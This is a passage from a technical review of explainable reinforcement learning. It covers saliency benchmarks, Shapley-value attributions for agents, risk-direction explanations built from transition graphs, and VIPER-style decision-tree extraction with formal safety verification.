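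Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that Atrey and colleagues still relied on inspecting maps by hand. They measured fidelity automatically for five methods, using DQN agents on four Atari games and 1,000 states per game. In one test, they hid the whole screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. In another test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that barely changes cannot reflect what the network learned. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended surprisingly little on the network's output layer, and Huber and colleagues developed a fix for this kind of problem.

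Such tests show whether a saliency map fits the network, but not whether a person's interpretation of the map is true, so they don't answer the main criticism by Atrey and colleagues.

Huber and colleagues also identified an ambiguity in what the maps explain. A DQN's output for an action combines how good the situation is with how much better this action is than the others. A pixel may therefore be salient because it shows that the game is going well, even if it is irrelevant to the choice between moving left and right.

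### Shapley values

Two other methods work on any list of features, not only on pixels. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each copy and fits a linear model to the results. Each feature's weight in that linear model is its importance.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff fairly among its members. Here the members are the features. If $v(C)$ is the payoff when only the features in the set $C$ are known, then the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

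$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features. In words, the features join the team one at a time, and $\phi_i$ is the average change in payoff when feature $i$ joins, taken over every possible order. Suppose that three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament of 100. Any two of them have a majority and none has one alone, so each party has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with two seats.

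The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only rule for dividing credit among features that satisfies four conditions. The values add up to the whole payoff. Features that make equal contributions get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the payoff gets none. If a payoff is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for those two.

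The difficulty with agents is deciding what the payoff should be. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier uses of the method on agents were "incorrect or incomplete". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things that a person might want to explain, each with its own $v(C)$:

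- Behaviour: the probability of an action when only the features in $C$ are known. This is the average of $\pi(a \mid s')$ over the states $s'$ that the agent visits and that share those feature values.
- Outcome: the return (the total future reward) that the agent can expect if it must act on the features in $C$ alone whenever it is in this state, and knows every feature in all other states.
- Prediction: the return that someone would predict for this state from the features in $C$ alone.

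The main example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions. A sign at each gives the direction and distance to the destination: right and 10 miles at the first, left and 2 miles at the second. The car turns as the signs direct. It loses 1 point for every turn and gains 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map.

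When neither feature is known, the probability that the car turns right is 0.5, because it turns right at one of its two junctions. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction and determine the turn. At the first junction, the Shapley value of the direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0.25$, and the distance has the same value. The table lists the values for both features.

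| What the values explain | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: return the car can expect | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimate of that return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return, since both routes are equally good. The sign still lowers the predicted return, because a car 10 miles away has more penalized turns left than one 2 miles away.

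A feature can raise the outcome while lowering the prediction. Beechey and colleagues show this with a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue helps it choose its next guess, so the clue's value for the outcome is positive. But the clue leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one, so its value for the prediction is negative.

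Confusing the three leads to mistakes. For example, an agent playing noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent may have to block a line of two. The outcome values are highest for the opponent's two marks. The prediction values are zero for every square, because a perfect agent always draws and so no square helps to predict the result. Several earlier studies ran SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, on an agent's value function. The results explain a prediction, and Beechey and colleagues warn against reading them as reasons for the agent's moves.

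### What it means not to know a feature

In the car example, the distance gets half the credit for each turn, even if the car's policy uses only the arrow. This is because the calculation averages over states the car visits, and in those states the direction can be inferred from the distance. A Shapley value of this kind measures how much a feature helps predict the action. It doesn't show that the policy uses the feature, or that hiding the distance would change the turn.

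The second approach, which SHAP uses, fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. A feature that the policy never uses then always gets a score of zero. But this method may combine feature values that never occur together, and a network's output for an impossible state may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first approach for this reason, but accept that the choice may depend on the user. The second approach better suits a supervisor who wants to know what would happen if a sensor failed, as long as the filled-in states are realistic.

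Beechey and colleagues also caution that Shapley values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor the agent's internal reasoning. Even specialists can easily misread the values. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues correct their own 2023 discussion of a taxi task, which had accidentally swapped the contributions of the $x$ and $y$ coordinates.

The values also cannot simply be combined to explain the whole policy. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average value of any feature, over all the states the agent visits, is exactly zero for both behaviour and prediction. This is because each value measures a departure from the agent's average, and the departures cancel out. Ranking features globally therefore requires ignoring the signs or using a different set of states.

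The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation needs $v(C)$ for every subset of the features. The walking robot has 24 features, and therefore nearly 17 million subsets. The largest exact example in the 2025 paper is a game of Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 grid, with 16 features and about 175,000 states.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the Shapley values for all states at once. In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states took about as many updates as training on one with 24 features. Nobody can compute the exact values for a game that large, so the accuracy of those estimates is unknown. Continuous states remain a problem because the method requires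 the frequency with which the agent visits each state, and a log contains only a sparse sample of a continuous space.

### From Shapley values to a readable rule

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) object in *From Explainability to Interpretability* that local scores do not let anyone predict what an agent will do next, so they use the scores to build a simple policy. They record states from 100 runs of a trained agent, calculate the Shapley values of every feature in each state, and sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions. Then they find states on the border between two clusters, where the agent is about equally likely to take either action, and fit a linear equation to them.

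For an agent trained with PPO on Cartpole, the result is to push the cart right if

$$0.193x + 0.523\dot{x} + \theta + \dot{\theta} \geq 0.0014$$

and left otherwise. Here $x$ and $\dot{x}$ are the position and speed of the cart, and $\theta$ and $\dot{\theta}$ are the angle of the pole and the speed at which it is turning. Put simply, the cart should move in the direction in which the pole is falling. Rules for three agents, trained with different algorithms, all reached the maximum score of 500 over 10 episodes.

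The results for Mountain Car are less convincing. Li and colleagues report that the rules for two of the three agents scored better than the agents themselves, which means the rules do not behave like the agents they are supposed to explain. The paper also measures reward rather than how often a rule and its agent agree.

Two of the rules also have a problem as printed. The PPO agent's rule is to push left only if $\dot{x} < 0.35x - 0.3$. In the standard version of the task, the position is never above 0.6 and the velocity is never below −0.07, so this condition is never true. The rule for the third agent, trained with an algorithm called A2C, has the same defect. A car that follows either rule would always push right, and its engine is too weak to climb the hill that way. Li and colleagues may have rescaled the inputs, or the coefficients may contain an error. The DQN agent's rule does make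 sense, since it pushes the car roughly in the direction it is already moving. Readable rules let a reader make these checks in a few minutes, which would be impossible with a network's weights.

### What attribution leaves out

Even an accurate attribution explains only a single choice, which is why Topin and Veloso preferred to draw a graph of the whole policy. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Baier, Keane and colleagues likewise object that attribution does not show how an action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. They report no experiments, but the point follows from the formula for behaviour, which has no term for what happens after the action.

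Explaining the outcome is only a partial answer, because the return covers every later step but reduces them all to one number. A supervisor could learn that the second road sign is worth 5 points, 2.5 for each feature, without learning that a car unable to read it would drive off the map half the time. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) instead tracks SHAP values over time for an agent that controls an industrial compressed-air system. The curves show how each feature's importance changes during a control sequence, but each point still concerns a single decision.

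Attribution methods also don't account for reachability. LIME alters features without checking whether the agent could reach the altered state from its current one. A robot next to a wall is only a short distance from the other side, but it may have no way of getting there. Averaging over visited states, as Beechey and colleagues do, avoids impossible states but doesn't fully solve this problem, because a state visited in another run may be unreachable in this one. Reachability matters most for questions about danger, where a supervisor needs to know what could happen next.

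### The direction of risk

Davoodi and Komeili's method adds reachability by combining features with a transition model. It calculates the direction of risk as a vector $g$, with one number per feature, in five steps:

1. Build an environment graph from a log of past moves. The first state becomes the representative of the first node. Each later state joins a node if it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of that node's representative, and otherwise starts a new node. Logged moves between nodes become the edges.
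2. Mark every node that contains a fatal state, such as a fall, as risky. Then mark every node whose outgoing edges all lead to risky nodes, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Find the node closest to the agent's present state and collect all the nodes within $n$ moves of it.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the risky nodes in this collection from the safe ones, using the features of each node's representative.
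5. Read the classifier's weights as $g$. A large positive weight means that increasing the feature goes with more risk.

The second step extends the warning to earlier states. If a robot has leaned so far that every recorded continuation ends in a fall, its state counts as risky before it hits the ground. A recovery may still be possible but missing from the log, so the label depends on the log as well as on the task.

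The choice of $\epsilon$ matters for the same reason. If it is too small, hardly any states merge and each run becomes a separate path through the graph. Every state in a failed run then looks certain to lead to failure, because the graph contains no alternative path, and every state in a successful run looks safe. If $\epsilon$ is too large, very different states end up in one node. The search depth $n$ involves a similar tradeoff. A short search detects danger only when it is almost too late, while a long one is no longer local. Davoodi and Komeili found the results relatively sensitive to $n$, though the range of sensible values was small.

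The linear classifier keeps the explanation short, but it can express only one direction. If a robot could fall forwards or backwards from its current state, the two dangers would pull the weights in opposite directions and might partly cancel out. Davoodi and Komeili leave tasks with several separate areas of risk to future work. The basic version also treats every node within reach equally, so a fall that happened once in the log counts as much as one that happened every time.

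### Actionable features

A feature with a large weight isn't always useful to a person. Davoodi and Komeili call a feature actionable if a person can imagine a series of actions that would change it in a fairly predictable way. The angle of a robot's hip joint is actionable because the joint has a motor. The tilt of the robot's body and its vertical speed are hardly actionable, since they result from everything else the robot does. If a task has no actionable features, someone has to construct them from its existing features.

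In the Bipedal Walker results, some of the largest weights belonged to the robot's 10 distance readings, which Davoodi and Komeili dismissed as unhelpful for understanding why it fails. Dismissing them is reasonable, but it means a person decides which of the highest-scoring features to take seriously after seeing the scores. Atrey and colleagues criticised the same freedom in how people interpret saliency maps. Choosing the actionable features before calculating $g$ would reduce the problem.

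### The walker and the lander

For Bipedal Walker, Davoodi and Komeili logged about 600,000 interactions while training an agent with the TD3 algorithm. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and every feature scaled between 0 and 1, the graph had about 150,000 nodes, of which about 900 were risky. In one example, the actionable features with the largest weights were the angle and speed of the front leg's hip joint. Davoodi and Komeili interpret this as a warning that moving the leg further and faster would make the robot fall forward.

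They also compared three stages of the agent's training, which they called bad, better and good. For each stage, they recorded a run without a fall and plotted the number of moves, up to six, to the nearest risky node at every time step. They report a noticeable difference between the stages but give no figures for it.

For the bad agent, they then drew the direction of risk over a whole run as an image, with one column per time step and one row per feature. The direction changed little, which they took to mean that the robot was always liable to fall backwards. Unlike a single explanation, the image distinguishes a constant weakness from a momentary one. But the robot didn't fall in that run, so the run doesn't confirm the diagnosis. A direct test would be to push the hip joint in the direction of $g$ and count the falls.

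The graph for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land on a marked pad, was much smaller. About 400,000 interactions gave some 4,000 nodes with $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 300 of them risky. Davoodi and Komeili extended the search to 10 moves and counted only crashes as fatal, not soft landings in the wrong place. The distance to risk again differed between the three stages of training, so the method can be informative about danger even when danger is not the same as failure. During one part of the bad agent's run, the direction of risk almost completely reversed. Davoodi and Komeili attribute this to the craft tilting the other way, which put it in danger of tipping over on the opposite side.

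In both tasks, the three agents were the same agent at different stages of training, and that training had supplied the log. The experiments therefore don't test Davoodi and Komeili's claim that a finished graph can be used to explain any agent in the same environment. A new agent that walks differently might spend most of its time in states that the graph doesn't cover.

### Lava behind a wall

Davoodi and Komeili compared their method with LIME on a single map they designed, in which an agent moves through a grid of floor tiles, walls and deadly lava. The agent sees only the types of the tiles around it, and an explanation such as "make this tile more lava and less wall" is useless. Davoodi and Komeili therefore constructed two actionable features, the agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates relative to its starting point. They built a graph with 42 nodes from a log of 1,000,000 random moves. The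 search found no risky node within 10 moves of the starting position, so there was no direction of risk.

For LIME, they shifted the $x$ or $y$ coordinate by up to three tiles, discarded positions inside walls, and labelled the remaining positions 1 for lava and 0 for anything else. LIME returned the vector (53.74, 0.0), which points right, towards lava on the far side of a wall. The agent could not move that way, so the warning was false.

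This example clearly shows how ignoring reachability can produce a bad explanation, but it is much weaker evidence about LIME as a way to explain agents. LIME is normally applied to the agent's policy, but Davoodi and Komeili applied it to a label marking where the lava was. Their own method also fits a linear model to labelled points around the agent. The essential difference is that their method found its points by following recorded moves, while LIME generated them by shifting coordinates. If LIME had received only the positions that the agent could reach within 10 moves, it would have found no lava either.

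They admit that the map is an extreme case, but still conclude that LIME and other methods based on altering features are unsuitable for reinforcement learning. One map can't support that conclusion, because it shows that such an error is possible but not how often it occurs in ordinary tasks. It also has no bearing on questions about why an agent prefers one action to another. A more informative test would compare the two methods over many maps and starting points, and count how often each one identifies a danger that the agent then meets.

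### Intensive-care records

The last experiment used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Davoodi and Komeili described each patient by 47 health features at four-hour intervals, which gave about 270,000 states and, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, about 170,000 nodes. Patients in similar states may either die or recover, so a simple division into risky and safe would not work. Instead, each node $s$ starts with a risk of

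$$R_0(s) = 0.5 + \frac{s_{\text{fatal}}}{2\,s_{\text{total}}}$$

if any patient died there, and 0 otherwise. Here $s_{\text{total}}$ is the number of recorded states in the node and $s_{\text{fatal}}$ is the number in which the patient died. The risk then spreads backwards through the graph over 50 rounds:

$$R_{i+1}(s) = (1-l)\,R_i(s) + l\,\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k R_i(k)^2\,V(s,k)}{\sum_k V(s,k)}}$$

The sums run over the nodes $k$ that follow $s$, and $V(s,k)$ is the number of recorded moves from $s$ to $k$. With $l = 0.01$, each round moves a node's risk 1% of the way towards an average of the risks of the nodes that follow it. Squaring gives the most dangerous successors extra weight. Because the risk is now continuous, linear regression replaces the classifier when calculating $g$.

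Davoodi and Komeili show two patients as examples. The one who died had a visible risk before death, while the one who survived did not. They explicitly do not claim success, because they had no robust way to validate the result and real-world tests might be unethical.

Their caution is also justified because the graph has only about 1.6 states per node, which is close to the situation they warn about, where runs hardly ever merge. The patients also seem to come from the same records as the graph. If a patient's final states share their nodes with no other patient, the node for the death has a risk of 1, and the risk of the node just before it rises to about 0.4 after 50 rounds, whatever the patient's symptoms were. Some of the warning before death may therefore come from the recorded death itself. Building the graph without some of the patients and then calculating their risk would show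 how much of the warning remains.

Doctors made the treatment decisions in these records, not a reinforcement learning agent. The method can still be applied to them because it does not use the policy as an input. For the same reason, it explains the danger near an agent but not why the agent chose its action. Two robots in the same state get the same direction of risk from the same graph, even if one is about to correct its balance and the other is about to fall.

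## Extracting a policy that can be read and proved safe

Proving that a walking robot will never fall requires the rule it acts by, in a form simple enough to reason about. A policy graph or a direction of risk can't provide this proof because both depend on a log, which may not include every way of falling. Policy extraction aims to supply such a rule by training a simple surrogate to copy the robot's network.

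The most common surrogate is a decision tree. Each internal node tests one feature against a number, for example whether the battery is above 30%, and the result determines which branch to follow. Every path ends in a leaf, which specifies an action. The leaves divide the state space into boxes, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box, so a proof can deal with a few dozen boxes instead of infinitely many states.

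*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known extraction algorithm. VIPER produces decision trees mainly because they are easy to verify, and it trains them to copy a neural network because trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. An older method that does so averaged only 104 out of 200 points on cart-pole after 200,000 practice runs.

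### Imitation with DAgger

A surrogate trained only on recordings of the network may make mistakes in states the recordings don't include. Its mistakes lead it into such states, so one mistake makes others more likely.

DAgger, an imitation algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples. It runs the student policy and records the action the teacher would have taken in each state the student reaches. It adds these examples to the data, trains a new student on everything collected so far, and repeats. The data therefore include the states that the student's mistakes lead to.

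DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad, although some are harmless and others end the game. This matters for a small tree, which cannot match the teacher in every state.

### VIPER step by step

VIPER uses the network's action values to tell these cases apart. It works as follows:

1. Run the network for a number of episodes and record the states it visits. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead.
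2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add the pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight $w(s)$.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm.
5. Return to the first step. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

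The weight is the gap between the value of the state and the value of the worst action available in it:

$$w(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s, a)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the network's policy. For the delivery robot that always takes the corridor, the junction has a value of 6 and the ramp 3, so the junction has a weight of 3. If the robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, the weight there is 0 and the tree doesn't need a branch for the choice.

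For networks that output action probabilities but no $Q$, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of $Q$. The weight then measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose.

### What the weighting achieves

Bastani and colleagues prove an error bound for Q-DAgger, the general algorithm behind VIPER. Let $J(\pi)$ be the cost of a policy, meaning its total reward with the sign reversed, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\varepsilon_N$ the average training loss of the best available student over $N$ rounds. The bounds on the copy $\hat\pi$ are

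$$\text{DAgger:}\quad J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

$$\text{Q-DAgger:}\quad J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\,\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

The last term is small and grows at most logarithmically. The factor $u$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. In cart-pole, one mistake can drop the pole and lose all later reward, so $u$ may be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound then grows with $T^2$ however well the copy does in dangerous states. Q-DAgger counts the lost reward in its training loss instead, so its bound grows only with $T$, provided that the copy is accurate in the critical states. Otherwise, the training loss is large and Q-DAgger loses its advantage.

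The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so the guarantee doesn't extend to VIPER, which is a heuristic version of the algorithm that the proof covers.

They illustrate the problem with a row of states. The largest reward is one step off the row near its left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in every state but one, where it fails to turn off towards the reward and so earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum. Counting disagreements therefore favours the first policy, even though it loses far more reward.

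However, VIPER's weights would not correct the ranking in this example. The weight $w(s)$ depends on the worst possible mistake in a state rather than the one the tree actually makes. Nearly every state in the row also has an action that ends the episode with no reward, so $w(s)$ is about equally large throughout. The example also shows that good performance does not guarantee a good explanation, because the policy that always goes right would be a good replacement for the best policy but a very misleading account of it.

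The weighting made trees much smaller. To reach a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 and DAgger needed 3,459.

### Proving that a tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues verified correctness, stability and robustness. Correctness means the agent never reaches a forbidden state. They could not prove correctness for Atari Pong because they had no equations for how the game's state changes, so they wrote a simpler version in which the opponent is a wall. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player loses if the paddle misses it at the bottom.

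An endless game can't be checked step by step, so the proof relies on an invariant: if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. Each return meets the starting condition again, so the guarantee repeats indefinitely. Forty steps are enough because the proof assumes that the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step. A ball that gets past the paddle never returns, so if the invariant holds for every starting state in the upper half, the agent never loses.

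Within each of the tree's boxes the action is fixed, so the next state is a linear function of the present one. This makes it possible to write the invariant as a logical formula over linear inequalities:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} \phi_t\Big) \wedge \psi_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \bigvee_{t=1}^{40} \psi_t$$

The condition $\phi_t$ means that the state at step $t$ follows from the previous one under the game's rules and the tree's action, and $\psi_t$ means that the ball is in the upper half at step $t$. In words, if the game follows its rules and the ball starts in the upper half, the ball is there again at some step from 1 to 40. The SMT solver Z3 searches for a game that makes the formula false and returns any such game as a counterexample. If none exists, the formula is proved for every starting position and speed it covers.

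The extracted tree had 31 nodes and a perfect average score over 50 test games. But Z3 found a counterexample showing that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top of the tree to override it. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. For each repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the agent never loses.

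This is the strongest result in the paper, and it depended on the tree being small enough to verify and to read. Verification revealed a fault that had not appeared in 50 perfect games, and because the tree was readable, a person could locate and repair the fault.

### Stability and robustness

Stability means that the system settles at its target. A cart-pole agent can earn the maximum reward by keeping the pole from falling, even if the pole keeps swinging, and neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a new tree to copy a classical controller calculated from the equations of motion. This tree had three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf for calculating the force.

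They proved its stability with a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else nearby, and it always decreases as the system moves, so the system must end up at the target. The calculation used a polynomial approximation of the physics, took 3.9 seconds, and covered every state in which all four features are within 0.03 of the target. Since the teacher was not a reinforcement learning agent, the result shows only that trees can be proved stable.

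Robustness means that small changes in the state do not change the action. For a tree, the calculation measures the distance from a state to the nearest box of states where the tree chooses a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states of Atari Pong. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

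The gap is large, but Reluplex checked a separately trained network, not the one VIPER had copied. Robustness is also a modest property. It can be checked without knowing how the game works, but it doesn't show that an agent plays well, since one that always moves its paddle up is perfectly robust but still loses the game.

| Task | Nodes | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
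| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Size of the robust region around five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

In half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree can copy a harder policy with a small loss of reward, but this tree is more than 300 times the size of the one for toy Pong.

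### Does the proof carry over to the network?

The main objection to this approach is that the proof covers the tree, not the network. In toy Pong, the failure that Z3 found in the tree did not occur in the original network. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other failures. Proving the repaired tree safe doesn't rule them out, because the network may act differently from the tree in a critical state.

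High fidelity does not close the gap. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while hunting for targets on a grid. Their trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. If a copy disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions, and an episode has $H$ steps, then the network's probability of an accident, $p_\theta$, satisfies

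$$p_\theta \le \hat{p} + H\varepsilon$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability proved for the tree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound says nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal point out. To carry over their collision figure of 0.3% and stay below their limit of 1%, the tree could disagree with the network only about once in 29,000 decisions.

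They therefore simulated the networks and compared the results. The estimated collision rate was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks, and the three safety properties they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The chance of capturing all the targets differed by up to 4.4 points. Most disagreements occurred in crowded areas, but only 7% were within two cells of another drone, which helps explain why the safety figures were closer.

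This is encouraging evidence about one task, but not a proof. It also weakens the case for checking the tree, because simulating the network for thousands of episodes already gives a direct estimate of its collision rate. Even the result for the trees relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For a team of seven, Farooq and Iqbal add up the possible errors in these estimates to 1.68 percentage points and conclude that the total stays below the 1% limit, but errors that large could clearly push it above.

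Another option is to verify the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists many tools for this, including Marabou, which extends Reluplex, and α,β-CROWN, which calculates bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs. The VIPER timings from 2018 are therefore a poor guide to how large the gap is now.

The most mature of these tools check one decision at a time. For example, they can check that a robot never chooses to go forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy can pass every check and still fail because small errors accumulate. Proofs about whole runs also need a model of the environment, and their approximations become looser with every step. Trees have their clearest advantage in these longer proofs.

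### Deploying the tree

The usual reply to the objection is to discard the network and deploy the tree. The proof then covers the policy that is running, and the tree's fidelity to the network no longer matters. But the tree is now a new agent rather than an explanation of the original one, so if it performs worse than the network, the deployed system does too.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) measured this loss in performance by copying ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees scored close to the networks they copied, and one for Lunar Lander did better, with 233 points against 149. The trees for walking and running robots lost far more, scoring 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on Half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2D. VIPER lost much less on Half-cheetah, but its tree had nearly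 5,000 leaves and it copied a weaker network, so either could account for the difference.

Deployment also requires inputs that a tree can use, such as the position of a ball instead of the pixels on a screen.

### Ten steps are not two hundred

For a deployed tree, a safety proof guarantees only the property that was proved. The cart-pole proof covered ten steps of a 200-step task and replaced the physics with a linear approximation. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested how much the short horizon matters by extracting 21 new trees with VIPER for the standard balancing task and trying to prove each one safe for 200 steps. They could not prove any of them safe, and for 20 they found actual starting positions from which the tree fails.

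Some of these trees had only two or four leaves, so a few failures would not be surprising. But even the three trees that scored at least 490 out of 500 had problems. All three were provably safe for ten steps, but none was provably safe for 200, and two had confirmed failures. One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions, a failure that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss.

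König and colleagues use reachability analysis. They start with a box that contains every possible starting state and cut it wherever the tree changes its action. Then they calculate where each piece could be one step later, and repeat the process. They enlarge each piece slightly to keep it box-shaped, so the pieces contain every state the agent could reach and perhaps some it could not. If no piece touches a forbidden state, the tree is safe, but a piece that touches one may be a false alarm. In 16 of 21 cases, starting from smaller boxes moved the first alarm to a later step, so the method underestimates how long a tree is safe.

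They also use the failures to repair the tree, which Bastani and colleagues had done by hand. Their program traces a failure back several steps and starts half of the new training episodes there, so that the tree practises the situations in which it fails. They applied it to trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, with these results:

- In cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Ordinary retraining with the same checks reached at least 85.2.
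- In a version of Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Ordinary retraining achieved this in 46.

Targeted practice helps, but much of the gain comes from repeated training and checking. The longer cart-pole proofs also came with a drop in average score, from 496 to 423. The verifier did not prove any cart-pole tree safe for all 200 steps, usually because it ran out of memory. Trees make long proofs easier, but these proofs remain difficult even on a task with four features and trees of depth seven.

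### Trees too large to read

A tree can also be verifiable but too large to read, since a computer can check thousands of nodes and a person can't keep that many in mind. Farooq and Iqbal report trees that make about 1,800 comparisons at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. They describe the full trees as objects for verification and suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes, which trace the paths to likely collisions.

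Even a huge tree can explain a single decision briefly, because a state follows only one path through it, which at depth 15 takes at most 15 comparisons. A 769-node Pong tree is therefore a good local explanation. It is a poor global one because a person can't get an overview of the policy from it, and so can't predict what the agent will do in a situation nobody has looked up.

Ringer and Tokic prune the tree to try to make it understandable as a whole again. Their program counts how often the agent visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and runs the shortened tree again. If the reward falls too far, it restores the nodes and tries a smaller batch. It also merges neighbouring leaves with the same action, which doesn't change the tree's behaviour. On cart-pole, this reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of performance.

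The results for the continuous version of Lunar Lander are harder to interpret. The tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. Smaller trees may sometimes generalise better, as Ringer and Tokic suggest. But scores varied so much between episodes, with standard deviations of 91 to 164, that some of the rise from 138 to 206 may be chance.

Pruning branches by how often they are visited can also make the policy less safe. A branch that handles emergencies is rarely visited, and removing it may not change average performance over ordinary episodes. The 12 failures in 100 million starts show how small a dangerous region can be. A proof about the original tree does not apply to the pruned one, so the tree has to be verified after pruning.

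The number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability. Ringer and Tokic concede that a larger tree with familiar features may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure features, and they did not test their trees on people. Readability also depends on what each node contains. Saulières describes oblique trees, in which each node compares a weighted sum of several features with a number. One such method needed only 1.1% of the network's parameters. The tree has fewer nodes, but each is harder to read than a test such as "is the battery above 30%?".

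### Policies written as programs

A program can sometimes be much shorter than a tree. "Move towards the ball" takes one line of code, because code can compare the ball's position with the paddle's. An ordinary tree can only compare each position with fixed numbers, so it needs many of these comparisons to approximate the same rule. This is probably one reason the Pong tree is so large.

Saulières describes several ways to find such programs. In 2018, Verma and colleagues searched for a program that imitates a trained network, and restricted the search to a small language so that it would finish in reasonable time. In 2019, Verma, Le and colleagues alternated between improving a network by reinforcement learning and finding the program closest to it. The search is the weak point of this approach, and according to Bastani and colleagues, networks outperformed the 2018 programs even on cart-pole.

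In 2024 Kohler and colleagues avoided the search by copying the network into an oblique tree and converting the tree into a Python program that a person can edit. In 2025 they proposed evaluating readable policies by distilling them into programs and using measures of program size as a proxy for readability. Ringer and Tokic built on both studies, but they objected to treating trees and neural networks as equally valid kinds of policy and kept only the trees. A small network written out in Python is still a list of multiplications, and its length alone isn't enough to judge whether a person can follow it.

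### Training a readable policy from the start

Copying has a more basic weakness, because the network is trained without accounting for what a tree can express. Topin, Milani and colleagues argue in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that the tree can be arbitrarily worse than the network, or needlessly large because it reproduces complications that the task doesn't require. They instead train a network so that its policy is a tree throughout training.

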